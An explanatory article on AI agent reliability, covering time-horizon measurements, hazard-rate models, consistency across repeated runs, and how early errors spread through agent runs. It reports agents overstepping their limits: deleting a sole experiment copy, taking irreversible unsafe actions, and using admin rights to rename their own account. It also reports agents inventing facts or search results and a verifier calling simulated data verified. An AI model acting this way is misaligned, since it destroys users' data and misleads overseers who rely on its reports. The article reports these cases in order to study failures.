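This is *p*ⁿ with minutes in place of steps, and the 50% horizon is a half-life. It also explains why an agent that can do one day's work can't be relied on to do two. An agent with a 50% chance of finishing Monday's work has a 25% chance of finishing both Monday's and Tuesday's.

If *h* is the 50% horizon, the formula gives the horizon at success rate *s* as *h* · ln *s* / ln 0.5. The 80% horizon is 0.32 times the 50% horizon, the 90% horizon about a seventh of it, and the 99% horizon about a seventieth. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, this predicts an 80% horizon of 19 minutes, fairly close to METR's 15.

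Ord found that a constant-hazard model fitted METR's data about as well as METR's own curve, with one parameter instead of two. Ord took this as indirect evidence that long tasks are chains of smaller ones, where failing any one means failing the whole task, and that the agents of early 2025 were poor at recovering from mistakes.

People did better on long tasks than a constant hazard would predict. They succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half, which implies only 6% at 12 hours, but their actual rate was above 20%. They may have been better at repairing their errors. But Ord also pointed out that the data combined people of different ability, which would produce the same pattern even if each person had a constant hazard.

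### Ord's correction

In February 2026, Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, withdrew the hypothesis of a constant hazard. Gus Hamilton had fitted METR's data with a Weibull curve, which engineers often use for the lifetimes of machines:

*S*(*t*) = exp(−(*t* / *c*)^κ)

Here *c* stretches or shrinks the whole curve, and κ, the shape, describes how the hazard changes over time. The hazard is constant when κ is 1, rises when κ is above 1, as in a machine that wears out, and falls when κ is below 1. When the hazard falls, a run that has lasted an hour is less likely to fail in the next minute than one that has just started. κ was below 1 for every model and around 0.6 for most of them. For people it was about 0.37.

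A lower shape makes success fall more slowly on long tasks but also lowers it on short ones:

| Task length | κ = 1 | κ = 0.6 (typical model) | κ = 0.37 (people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A tenth of the 50% horizon | 93% | 84% | 74% |
| The 50% horizon | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Four times the 50% horizon | 6% | 20% | 31% |

The 99% horizon therefore gets much shorter. Dividing the Weibull formula for 99% success by the one for 50% gives

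*t*₉₉ / *t*₅₀ = (ln 0.99 / ln 0.5)^(1/κ) = 0.0145^(1/κ)

With κ = 1, the ratio of the 99% horizon to the 50% horizon is 1/69, in line with Ord's original estimate. With κ = 0.6, it is 0.0145^1.667, or about 1/1,160. An agent with a 50% horizon of two hours would have a 99% horizon of 1.7 minutes if κ = 1 and 6 seconds if κ = 0.6.

These extrapolations are shaky. For people, the same formula puts the 99% horizon at about 1/93,000 of the 50% horizon. A person who succeeds half the time on tasks of an hour and a half would then be 99% reliable only on tasks lasting a seventeenth of a second, which is absurd. The curve fits the middle of the data, where most of the evidence is, but may not hold so far from it. Ord notes that METR's curve fits slightly better than the Weibull but predicts a 99% horizon about 20 times as long, and concludes that 99% horizons are "deeply uncertain".

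Hamilton's fits also suggest that newer models could do longer tasks at every level of success, but that the ratio between their 50% and 99% horizons hardly changed. The shape stayed near 0.6 over several years while the scale, *c*, grew.

### Tasks that differ in difficulty

A falling curve of this kind may say nothing about what happens during a task. Suppose that half of all tasks are easy, with a 90% chance of getting through each hour, and half are hard, with a 30% chance. The hazard is constant within every task. The success rates at different lengths are then:

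| Length of task | Easy tasks | Hard tasks | All tasks | Apparent chance of getting through the last hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 90% | 30% | 60% | 60% |
| 2 hours | 81% | 9% | 45% | 75% |
| 3 hours | 73% | 3% | 38% | 84% |
| 4 hours | 66% | 1% | 33% | 88% |

For any given task, the agent's chance of failing in the next hour stays constant. Agents appear to become more reliable as they go on in the column for all tasks because almost all the successes on long tasks come from the easy half.

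Ord mentioned this possibility in a footnote in 2025. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) shows that if each task has a difficulty that multiplies its hazard, and difficulty is unrelated to length, a Weibull curve with shape κ can arise from any within-task hazard whose own shape is κ or higher. A fitted shape of 0.6 is therefore compatible with a falling, constant or rising hazard within tasks. When Zhao simulated tasks with a constant hazard and varying difficulty, the fitted shape was 0.53, lower than that of a typical real model.

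METR's curve has the same problem whenever β is 1 or less, that is, when the 80% horizon is at most a quarter of the 50% horizon. The typical ratio of a fifth meets this condition. More data of the same kind would make the estimate of the curve more precise but would not show which explanation is right.

METR's tasks differ in difficulty. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, a GPT-5 agent always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest, so its success rate of roughly 50% doesn't mean it has an even chance on each task.

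### What repeated runs add

Running an agent several times on the same task helps separate the task's difficulty from chance. In the example of easy and hard tasks, the average success rate on one-hour tasks is 60%. If every task had that rate, two runs would both succeed 0.6 × 0.6 = 36% of the time. But both runs succeed on 81% of the easy tasks and 9% of the hard ones, which averages to 45%. That average is higher than 36%, which shows that some tasks are harder than others.

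The same number contains information about the hazard. Two successful one-hour runs of a task are as likely as one successful two-hour run if the hazard is constant, because both require the agent to get through two hours of equal risk. In the example, single runs on two-hour tasks also succeed 45% of the time. Zhao proves a general version. If *w* is the shape of the hazard within tasks, the chance that two runs of length *t* both succeed is

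*S*(2^(1/*w*) · *t*)

If *w* = 2, meaning the hazard rises, the chance would equal that of a single run on a task only 1.41 times as long. Researchers can work out *w* by comparing the two curves.

Zhao did this with METR's published runs and found no evidence that the hazard falls over the course of an individual task. For the five strongest models in METR's original data, it appeared to rise. In the newer data, it appeared to rise for nine of the ten strongest models, but for none of them when Zhao kept only the tasks for which METR had timed people rather than estimated their times.

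Even this method assumes that the start of a long task is as hard as a short task of the same kind. METR never tests one task at two lengths. If the first hour of a four-hour job is harder than a typical one-hour job, perhaps because the agent has to read a much larger program, success will fall quickly with length even if the hazard within each job is constant. Zhao proves that results recorded only at the end of each task usually can't reveal this, whatever statistical method is used.

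### The same steps in a longer task

Zhao tested the assumption by giving models tasks in which every step could be checked. The prompt contains a starting number and two lists. The model multiplies the number by the first entry in one list, adds the first entry in the other, and repeats this on the result with the next entry in each list. A 48-step task begins with the same 24 steps as its 24-step version, so the success rates on those steps should be equal if the assumption holds.

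Zhao fixed the plans for four experiments in advance. Each used 100 new tasks, with eight runs at each length and with the models' reasoning turned on:

| Experiment | Model | Steps in the two versions | Fall in accuracy on the shared steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot | Qwen3-8B | 24 and 48 | 15.5 points |
| Replication, at temperature 1 | Qwen3-8B | 24 and 48 | 14.0 points |
| Replication, at recommended settings | Qwen3-8B | 24 and 48 | 12.8 points |
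| Search for the cause | Qwen3-8B | 24 and 48 | 9.5 points |
| Second model | gpt-oss-20b | 48 and 96 | 31.5 points |

In the pilot, 697 of 800 runs got the first 24 steps right when the task had only 24 steps, compared with 573 of 800 when it had 48. In the replication at recommended settings, nearly all the extra failures within the first 24 steps of the longer task came near the end of that stretch. Among runs that were correct through step 18, 1.8% went wrong on steps 19 to 24 of the 24-step task, compared with 13.4% on the same steps of the 48-step task.

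The longer lists seem to have been the main cause. When Zhao gave Qwen3-8B lists of 48 entries but asked for only 24 results, accuracy fell by 11.5 points compared with lists of 24 entries. Asking for all 48 results made little further difference. The longer lists added only 144 tokens to the prompt, far fewer than in the long contexts people usually worry about. For gpt-oss-20b, about half of the fall came from the longer lists and much of the rest from asking for more results.

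The hazard also rose within a run on this task. If the hazard were constant, the chance of getting 48 steps right would be the square of the chance of getting the first 24 right. Qwen3-8B's actual success rate was 50 to 63 percentage points lower than that, so for at least some tasks, the second half was riskier than the first.

Zhao also gave the model steps 25 to 48 as a separate task, starting from the correct 24th number, and its error rate returned to about that of a short task. Splitting a long job into shorter ones may therefore help, as long as something other than the model can check the value passed from each part to the next.

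These were two fairly small open models doing arithmetic without tools, and the first wrong number in an answer counted as a failure even if later ones were right. An agent that runs tests and corrects its code may behave differently. But the result shows that *p* can depend on how long the whole task is, which undermines the assumption of a fixed accuracy per step in both the *p*ⁿ model and Ord's half-life.

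### Mistakes that cause more mistakes

Sinha and colleagues found in their running-total experiment that a model's earlier errors can also affect its later accuracy. The prompt supplied every number the model had to add, so it did not need to plan or recall anything from training.

All but the two smallest models were nearly perfect on the first turn. Yet even the best of this group, Qwen3-32B without reasoning, had made an error in more than half of its runs by turn 15. At a constant 99% accuracy per turn, it would have taken 69 turns to reach that point. Accuracy per turn fell as the conversation grew, so testing only the first turn would have greatly overstated the model's reliability.

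Accuracy fell partly because the context grew longer and partly because it contained errors. Models with more than 200 billion parameters, such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, were still almost perfect at turn 100 when the history was fully correct, but wrong answers in the history lowered their accuracy too. Sinha and colleagues call this effect of earlier errors self-conditioning. Their explanation is that a model learns in training to continue a text in the most likely way, and that the most likely continuation of a text full of errors is another error. They report the same effect in three more realistic agent tests, including one set in an online shop.

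Self-conditioning breaks the *p*ⁿ model's assumption of independence because one mistake makes later mistakes more likely. If an agent has a 1% error rate with a clean history and 5% after its first mistake, undoing the mistake's external effects isn't enough, because the wrong answer stays in the context unless the harness removes it. In the experiment, removing earlier turns reduced the effect, while telling the model to check its answers didn't fully eliminate it.

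The reasoning models didn't show the effect even when every earlier answer was wrong, possibly because they didn't refer back to those answers in their reasoning. Reinforcement learning, which rewards models for getting the right result, may also make them less inclined to simply continue the text.

Reasoning also let models do far more steps in a single answer. DeepSeek-V3 couldn't reliably add up even a handful of numbers without writing out its work, but R1, the reasoning model built on it, managed more than 100. Sinha and colleagues looked for the longest sum that each model got right at least 80% of the time:

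| Model | Steps in one answer | Accuracy per step this implies |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 | 99.81% |
| Grok 4 | 384 | 99.94% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 432 | 99.95% |
| GPT-5 | 2,176 | 99.99% |

The last column applies the *p*ⁿ formula. It probably overstates somewhat how well the models would do on agent tasks, because a model can add numbers in any order and in separate groups. Most agent tasks don't allow this.

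Reasoning models therefore largely avoid one cause of falling accuracy, but others remain. Both models Zhao tested were reasoning models, and they still did worse on the same steps when the task was longer. These controlled tests used models from 2025. The best evidence on how long a task the strongest current models can complete comes from METR's time horizons.

### The latest time horizons

Horizons have grown very quickly. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's was 59 minutes in early 2025. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports horizons of about five hours for Claude Opus 4.5 and about 12 hours for Opus 4.6, which was released two and a half months later. Cotra, who works at METR, predicted in January 2026 that the best model would reach 24 hours by the end of the year, but by March thought this was much too low.

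Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published METR's latest results on 20 November 2026 in the post *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this task length now doubles roughly every 3.6 months. Faisal adds that the models still do worse than people on open-ended work that requires judgment.

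The trend is more certain than the individual figures. Opus 4.6's 12-hour horizon had a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours, because the model solved most of METR's tasks and few of those tasks were very long. As of January, METR (2026) had timed people on only 5 of its 31 tasks longer than eight hours and relied on estimates for the rest. In May it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with that set of tasks, and the November update added longer tasks.

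*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculated the time horizons under different assumptions about how long the tasks take people. The doubling time never changed by more than 10%, but a consistent error in the human times, as large as the differences between individual people, would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

Increasing an AI's time horizon by the same factor doesn't always represent the same amount of progress. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) estimated how hard tasks of different lengths are for AI, and found that difficulty increased little between tasks that take people two minutes and tasks that take them 30. Going from a horizon of three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

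Work inside companies is also messier than METR's tasks, which have clear instructions and automatic scoring. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares 80% horizons from OpenAI's and Google's internal work with estimates for the same models based on METR's trend. The estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam made these estimates by converting scores on a general index of AI capabilities into horizons, which may account for some of the gap.

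### Why a long horizon doesn't give 99% reliability

A 50% horizon of a week is a remarkable achievement, but a company that wants an agent to work unattended usually needs it to succeed far more often than half the time. Taking a working week as 40 hours, the curves give very different answers about what else the agent can do:

| Assumed curve | 80% horizon | 99% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Constant hazard | 13 hours | 35 minutes |
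| METR's curve, with the 80% horizon at a fifth of the 50% horizon | 8 hours | 12 minutes |
| Weibull with κ = 0.6 | 6 hours | 2 minutes |

The 80% horizons differ by a factor of two and the 99% horizons by a factor of 17. Measured 80% horizons tend to fit the lower two rows better. For GPT-5, *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) quotes METR's figures of 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% and 25 minutes at 80%. A constant hazard would have given an 80% horizon of 44 minutes.

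METR expects horizons at higher reliability to follow a similar trend to the 50% horizon, and the stable shape parameter in Hamilton's fits supports this. The 99% horizon would then double as often as the 50% horizon but remain a small, constant fraction of it. To reach today's 50% horizon, the 99% horizon would need about six doublings with a constant hazard, or 22 months at the current pace, and about ten doublings with a shape parameter of 0.6, or three years.

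It is also hard to check whether an agent has a success rate of at least 99%. The agent has to succeed on about 300 independent tasks in a row before a developer can be 95% confident of that. METR doesn't report a 99% horizon because measuring one would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks would distort the result. If the scoring is wrong on 1% of the tasks, even a perfect agent would appear to fail 1% of the time.

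Retrying helps less than the average success rate suggests. If an agent had a 50% chance of success on each attempt at any task, and a perfect test could recognise a correct result, seven attempts would bring success above 99%. But among tasks near its horizon, GPT-5 always failed on about a third, because they required something it couldn't do. More attempts couldn't have raised its success rate for the whole group much above 67%.

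When failures come from occasional errors, catching those errors can make an agent more reliable than a longer horizon alone would. If a fatal error is equally likely at every step, raising an agent's success rate from 50% to 99% on the same tasks requires cutting fatal errors by a factor of 69, so something has to catch and repair 98.6% of them. A thorough set of automated tests might do that for a program, as Bun's tests did for much of the port to Rust. A shop has no such test for whether a reply treats a customer fairly, but code can still check a refund before the shop sends any money.

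## Why the same request can take different paths

An agent can handle the same request differently on two runs, even if its instructions haven't changed. This unpredictability can mean differences in wording, in the sequence of steps or in the final outcome, and a difference in one doesn't always come with a difference in the others.

### Wording, steps and outcomes

In the refund run, the agent listed the payments only after the refund tool had rejected a second refund. On another run, it might list the payments first and never attempt the refund, but the customer would still get the same payout form. If the agent instead took the rejection to mean that the customer already had the money, the outcome would change. The wording of the reply would probably differ every time.

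Differences in wording matter when another program has to read the reply, or when a sentence commits the shop to something. Differences in outcome matter to customers, who expect the same answer as anyone else with the same complaint. Differences in the steps taken affect the cost, and they can matter even if every run ends well. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an airline agent that changes a booking correctly but skips the identity check. The caller was the right person this time, but someone who had guessed the booking reference could also have changed the booking.

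Yagubyan (2026), in *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, measured some of these differences separately. Six models each did 19 office tasks ten times, using simulated tools that always gave the same result for the same input. To compare two runs, Yagubyan counted the edits needed to turn one list of tool names into the other:

similarity = 1 − edits / length of the longer list

The first refund run has four tool calls. Removing the failed refund leaves three, so the similarity is 1 − 1/4, or 0.75. Some other measures count only identical sequences as agreement, so a single inserted action makes two runs count as completely different, as *GraphACM* (2026) points out.

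The average similarity between tool sequences was 0.87. Agreement between the arguments was lower, at 0.69, and fewer than 5% of the final replies matched word for word. The differences in arguments were mostly harmless, such as "Alice" in one search and "alice" in another, and had no detectable relation to success. Differences in the tools were related to success. In the more consistent half of the model and task combinations, 90.2% of runs were correct, compared with 61.2% in the other half. Part of this gap exists because the scoring marked a run wrong if it left out a required tool.

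### Counting the possible paths

A chain has one path and a router with four branches has four, so a developer can test them all. An agent that chooses among eight tools at each of ten steps has 8¹⁰ possible tool sequences, or about 1.07 billion. Testing one per second would take 34 years. Different arguments to the same tool add more paths. For example, a refund tool that accepts any whole number of pounds from 1 to 100 has 100 versions of the same step.

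Most of these sequences never occur. Many make no sense, such as sending a payout form ten times, and some tools need information that only another tool can supply. The model is also much more likely to choose some actions than others. If its most likely next action has a 95% chance at each of ten steps, a single sequence accounts for 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%, of all runs. In Yagubyan's test, the models averaged 1.6 to 3.3 different tool sequences in ten runs, though most of the tasks needed only a few calls.

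Even different requests often start the same way. Abuzakuk and colleagues found that after five steps, at least 14.3% of the tasks in AppWorld, a set of simulated phone and web apps, were on an equivalent path. They counted some paths as equivalent even though the steps came in a different order. For example, an agent that deletes three calendar events leaves the same calendar whichever it deletes first.

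Rare paths are hard to catch in testing. A path that occurs once in 1,000 runs has a 90% chance of not appearing in 100 test runs, but a shop with 10,000 requests a month would see it about ten times a month. A test that requires one exact sequence of steps would fail good runs that took another route. Developers can instead check the final state of the database and a few rules that every run must obey. A limit inside the refund tool is better still, because it applies on every path, including untested ones.

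### Succeeding every time

The usual measure of whether an agent can repeat a success is pass^k, the probability that *k* separate runs of the same task all succeed. An average success rate doesn't show this. An agent with a 90% chance of success on every run of a task has about a 43% chance (0.9⁸) of succeeding eight times in a row.

Another agent might always solve nine tasks out of ten and never solve the tenth. Its average is also 90%, and its pass^8 is the same because it solves the same nine tasks every time. This agent is much better for a job that runs every night. A developer can find the task it always fails and give it to a person.

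Both agents have a 43% chance of getting eight unrelated requests, drawn at random, all right, because each agent has a 90% chance of handling any one of them correctly. If a reliable test can detect failures, the agent that fails at random is better, because retrying helps only that agent.

To estimate pass^k, researchers run each task *n* times, count the successes *c*, and average this quantity over all tasks:

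C(*c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* runs out of *n*. With four successes in five runs, both runs succeed in six of the ten pairs, so the estimate of pass^2 is 0.6. Squaring the observed 80% success rate would give 0.64, but this method gives slightly high estimates on average.

METR's agents tend to solve a given task either every time or never. Zhao cites an analysis by Nguyen and Fithian, who found that 83% of METR's sets of repeated runs were unanimous, meaning all successes or all failures. They would have expected about 60% if the runs were independent. An agent with an even chance on a task would be unanimous over six runs only 3% of the time, so for most tasks, a given agent's chance of success must be close to zero or one. Differences in difficulty between tasks of the same length would produce the same agreement even if no run influenced another.

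Because of this, requiring repeated success shortens time horizons less than it would if all tasks of the same length were equally hard. Zhao cites another analysis of the task length at which agents succeed in all four of four attempts half the time. That length was about 2.3 to 2.4 times shorter than the ordinary 50% horizon. With equally hard tasks, METR's typical curve would make it about seven times shorter.

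Agents that operate a computer through its screen, mouse and keyboard are less consistent. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues, 2026) reports that an agent using GPT-5 solved about 78% of the tasks in OSWorld, a standard test, at least once in ten attempts, but only about 36% all ten times. On roughly four tasks in ten, a single demonstration could therefore have shown either a success or a failure.

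### Where the variation comes from

Sampling is the most obvious source of variation between runs, and one different tool call can change every step after it. When runs differed in Yagubyan's test, the first difference came in the first two steps 60% of the time, but the tasks were short, so there were few later steps where runs could differ.

The environment also varies. A web page may load more slowly, a search may return new results, or another customer may buy the last lamp. The request itself may be ambiguous, as in Yagubyan's "Help me prepare for my meetings tomorrow", which could mean reading old emails, writing notes or both. Agreement between the arguments was 0.52 on tasks like this, compared with 0.72 on clearly specified tasks.

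Different wording can change the result even when the meaning is clear. When Rabanser and colleagues rewrote requests in the casual style of real users without changing the content, some models became less accurate.

The model also changes over months. Toloka's *gpt 5.6 got smarter then it kept acting* reports the data company's own tests, in which agents ran 711 tasks five times each and had to leave a database in exactly the right state. Upgrading from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 raised the success rate by 3.0 percentage points, but replacing GPT-5.5 with GPT-5.6 Sol at the same medium reasoning setting lowered it by 3.7 points. A team that has measured its agent's reliability therefore has to measure it again after a model upgrade, even if the new model is better in general.

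Setting the temperature to zero removes only the randomness from sampling. Rounding and batch sizes can still change which token the model picks, and the reasoning models that Rabanser and colleagues tested didn't let users set a temperature. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues ran three open models at temperature zero with software that also removed the batch effect. One of these models, OpenCUA, succeeded on 25.9% of single runs, but it succeeded on all three runs for only 18.0% of tasks. The two figures would have been equal if the agent had been fully deterministic and had seen identical screens. The remaining variation probably came from the computer it was operating.

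They also tested cosmetic changes to the environment and clearer instructions. The table shows how often agents succeeded three times out of three:

| Change | Model | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling removed | Qwen3-VL-8B | 22.2% | 16.6% |
| Sampling removed | OpenCUA | 12.5% | 18.0% |
| Sampling removed | UI-TARS-1.5 | 15.2% | 20.5% |
| Cosmetic changes to the environment | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 61.2% | 55.7% |
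| Cosmetic changes to the environment | GPT-5 | 45.4% | 41.6% |
| Cosmetic changes to the environment | Kimi 2.5 | 35.7% | 35.5% |
| Clearer instructions | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 61.2% | 67.3% |
| Clearer instructions | GPT-5 | 45.4% | 57.6% |
| Clearer instructions | Kimi 2.5 | 35.7% | 38.2% |

Removing the sampling helped two models and hurt the third. A deterministic agent always takes the same action in the same situation, so it repeats its mistakes as well as its successes. Clearer instructions helped all three models tested, but the gains are probably larger than a real user could achieve, because the rewritten instructions drew on the scoring script and revealed what the test would check.

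Some variation remained even when the instructions were clear, because an agent can choose between several reasonable strategies, some more fragile than others. Giving GPT-5 a plan based on its earlier runs, and refining that plan once, raised the rate at which it succeeded all three times from 57.6% to 65.1%. Doing the same for Claude slightly lowered its rate.

### How consistent recent agents are

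Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026, with the temperature at zero where possible. They used the research questions in GAIA and 26 airline customer-service tasks from τ-bench, after excluding 24 that earlier work had found to contain errors. Their protocol was to run each task five times. If *p* is the share of successful runs on a task, its outcome consistency is

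(2*p* − 1)²

Five successes or five failures score 1, four successes out of five score 0.36, and three score 0.04. Since reliable failure gets full marks, the score has to be read next to accuracy. Princeton University publishes the team's results online, and these come from *Claude 3 Haiku on τ-bench (airline, clean)*, *GPT-5.2 on τ-bench (airline, clean)*, *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* and *Benchmark: GAIA*:

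| Model and tasks | Accuracy | Outcome consistency | Similarity of action order | Telling successes from failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku, airline | 20.5% | 0.76 | 0.61 | 0.41 |
| GPT-5.2, airline | 60.3% | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.57 |
| GPT-5.5, airline | 79.5% | 0.83 | 0.82 | 0.72 |
| GPT-5.5, GAIA | 62.8% | 0.60 | 0.53 | 0.76 |

On the airline tasks, accuracy almost quadrupled between the oldest and newest of these models, while outcome consistency rose by only 0.07. The oldest model was consistent mainly because it failed the same tasks every time. The published airline figures fit three runs per task rather than five. If there were three, Claude 3 Haiku had mixed results on seven of the 26 tasks, GPT-5.2 on six and GPT-5.5 on five. With so few tasks, these differences could easily be due to chance.

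GPT-5.5 was much less consistent on GAIA, where it has to search the open web and can approach a question in many ways. Across models, agents tended to use a similar mix of actions on each run but in a different order. Larger models were often less consistent than smaller ones, possibly because they can solve a task in more ways.

Rabanser and colleagues accept that a perfectly accurate agent would also be perfectly consistent, but they argue that agents are still far from perfect accuracy on realistic tasks, so better models have not yet removed the need to measure consistency separately. They also accept that varied paths can be useful, because an agent that explores several approaches may get past an obstacle that would stop a rigid one. This flexibility is much of the reason for using an agent. In the refund system, the shop would want the route to vary with the facts of the case, but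 it would want the same decision whenever the facts are identical.

### Whether agents can predict their own failures

Inconsistency would do less harm if an agent could flag the runs that had gone wrong. Rabanser and colleagues asked each agent, after it finished a task, to rate its confidence from 0 to 100. They measured calibration, which is whether the stated confidence matches the success rate, and discrimination, which is whether successes get higher confidence than failures. An agent that reports 80% confidence every time and succeeds on 80% of tasks is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence is useless for deciding which runs a person should check.

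Calibration has improved noticeably in recent models, while discrimination has improved on the airline tasks but not on GAIA. The last column of the table shows discrimination, the probability that a randomly chosen success received higher confidence than a randomly chosen failure, so guessing would score about 0.5. On the airline tasks, GPT-5.5 scores 0.72, compared with 0.57 for GPT-5.2. But on GAIA, the most accurate of the 15 agents (79.2% correct) scored only 0.57 for discrimination. If a shop had staff review the refunds its agent was least confident about, they would catch some of the errors but miss many others.

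*When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (2026) found that agreement between runs detected failures better than stated confidence did for Claude, GPT-5 and Llama models, with scores of 0.65 to 0.74 on the same scale. Taking a majority vote among the runs raised accuracy by at most two percentage points, so disagreement was more useful for deciding what to check than for finding the right answer. Comparing runs also multiplies the cost, and it works only if the extra runs change nothing outside the agent. An agent can answer a research question five times, but the shop would need a copy of its payment system to let an agent try the same refund five times.

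## How an early error spreads and why its source is hard to find

An agent's mistake can become visible long after the step that caused it. Each step builds on the ones before, so one false statement in the context can lead to many actions that would be sensible if the statement were true.

### From a wrong belief to a lasting effect

In the refund run described earlier, the refund tool rejected a second refund for order 4417, and the agent then found that the bank had returned the first one. Suppose that in another run it doesn't check. The error could spread like this:

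1. The model concludes that the customer already has the money.
2. It saves a note in the shop's store: "Refund received, customer claimed again."
3. The customer complains a week later. The harness loads the note but not the payment record, and the model treats the note as fact.
4. The model calls a tool that reports the customer for attempted fraud.
5. The payment company blocks the customer's account.

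"Belief" here means a statement that the model's text and actions take for granted. The shop can delete the note and restore the agent to its state before step 1, but the customer's account will stay blocked.

Wang and colleagues describe such cases with three terms from the study of reliable computers. A fault is a possible cause of an error, an error is a deviation in the system's state, and a failure occurs when the system doesn't do what it was supposed to do. In the example, the hasty conclusion is the fault, the false note is an error and the fraud report is a failure. A fault doesn't always lead to a failure, because the agent might still check the payments before it acts on the note.

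A run can also complete its task and still count as a failure. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that ran out of disk space while building a project. It cleared the largest directory it could find, which held the only copy of a long-running experiment. The test scored the run as solved. The paper's audit of 2,518 runs found 65 unsafe actions, three quarters of them irreversible. The two models that judged these actions often disagreed, so the count is approximate.

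Restoring an agent's state can cause new harm. If the agent pays £38 and the harness then restores its state from before the payment, the context no longer shows that the shop has paid, and the agent may pay again. Ordinary payment software avoids this by sending the same identifier with every retry, but a model writes each request afresh and may change the identifier. Wang and colleagues cite a test in which simple retries after a lost confirmation duplicated the outside effect in 53% of trials.

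The agent that renamed its own account "Alex Turner" had administrator rights in its simulated company's chat. Instead of searching the directory for Alex, it opened the user administration page and changed its own name there. It then assumed that the message it had sent to a different colleague had reached Alex, waited 81 turns for a reply, and never changed the name back.

Only two of the agent's 98 actions, the renaming and the message, changed anything outside the agent. Restoring the agent to its state before the renaming would have removed the false belief but left the account with the wrong name.

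### How one wrong step leads to another

Rahman and colleagues studied runs in which agents repaired software, worked at a command line or analysed biological data. In most of these runs, human annotators had marked every step as correct or incorrect. In software repair, 3.0% of the steps that followed a correct step were wrong, compared with 40.4% of those that followed a wrong one. At the command line, the figures were 5.3% and 58.1%.

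This doesn't prove that each mistake caused the next, since a hard task can cause several mistakes on its own. Sinha and colleagues' experiment is better evidence of causation because they inserted the earlier mistakes themselves, but the reasoning models they tested resisted the effect.

After their first mistake, agents still solved the task in 30.5% of runs. The feedback they received seems to have mattered more than whether they noticed the mistake. Coding agents overlooked their own error in 76% of cases but still solved 72% of the tasks, because they could find the problem from failing tests and error messages. Command-line agents usually noticed something was wrong but solved only 19%.

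Many failed runs end without any visible sign of trouble. In 84.1% of the failed software and command-line runs, the last step looked correct on its own. Song and Cai (2027), in *World Model Science*, a paper for a 2027 conference, measure this kind of mismatch as

gap = *L* − *F*

where *L* is 1 if the agent's action is valid and 0 if it isn't, and *F*, between 0 and 1, measures how closely the state implied by the agent's record matches the true one. On GAIA's research questions, the gap reached 0.857 when agents drew intermediate conclusions. *F* was therefore at most 0.143 on average, even though the actions themselves were mostly valid. However, agents doing simulated household tasks recovered from wrong beliefs fairly easily, so an early error doesn't always persist.

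### Ninety-five failed runs

Wang and colleagues traced the errors in 95 failed runs from where they entered to where they surfaced. The runs came from six multi-agent systems, but 88 came from just two, Magentic-One and CaptainAgent. Magentic-One has an orchestrator and four specialists, for the web, files, code and the command line. CaptainAgent has a manager that assembles a new team for each question. A separate instance of Claude read each run in full and filled in a 38-field form, citing a specific step or line whenever it recorded where something happened.

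The fault that led to the failure usually occurred early, at a median of 18% of the way through the run, and the failure became visible a median of 67% of the run later. In 42% of runs, the agent made a wrong decision although it had adequate information. In 26%, it made something up, such as a fact or the result of a search it had never done. Agents also passed placeholders to tools, including the file path `path_to_local_copy`, and the tools reported success.

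Most of the runs contained evidence that could have exposed the error:

| What the record showed | Runs out of 95 |
|---|---|
| Evidence against the error before the run failed | 68 |
| An agent acted on this evidence | 7 |
| An agent mentioned the evidence but carried on | 19 |
| An agent had the evidence in its context but never mentioned it | 41 |
| An agent or tool flagged a problem | 29 |
| A response followed, usually a retry or a new plan | 34 |
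| A response removed the whole error | 0 |

In one of the 19 runs where an agent mentioned the evidence but carried on, a verifier noted that the distances to some gyms were "simulated" and still reported the gyms as verified. When agents did respond to a problem, they typically changed the next action but kept the belief behind it, and the same loop recurred in a different form.

The way the annotator selected faults helps explain the zero in the last row. For each failed run, the annotator looked for the earliest fault whose consequences reached the failure. If an agent had fully repaired the resulting error, the annotator would have recorded a different fault. The agents did repair some other errors.

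The annotators judged that restoring the agent's own state to just before the fault would have been enough in 35 of the 95 runs. In 56 others, the fault lay in the plan, the task description or the rule for stopping, so the restored agent would have repeated it. In the remaining four, the error had already spread to state that several agents shared. Nobody restored the agents and ran them again to check. Since the agents' choices are partly random, some of the 56 runs might have gone better the second time.

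No human checked a sample of the annotations, but 88 of the runs already had human labels for the step that decided the failure. Claude's label matched the human label in 40 runs and was within one step of it in 52, including those 40. It was earlier than the human label in 37 runs and later in 11. This is modest support for the annotations, because most of these runs had only about nine steps, so a random guess would often be within one step. On the longer Magentic-One runs, Claude's label was within one step only 45% of the time.

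*Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* (2026) notes that both main systems generated their runs with GPT-4o, a 2024 model, so current agents may use contrary evidence better. None of the 95 runs changed a shared or outside system, and the renamed account comes from a different dataset. The study therefore shows how false beliefs spread within a group of agents, but not how often they cause lasting damage outside the group.

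### Where longer tasks break

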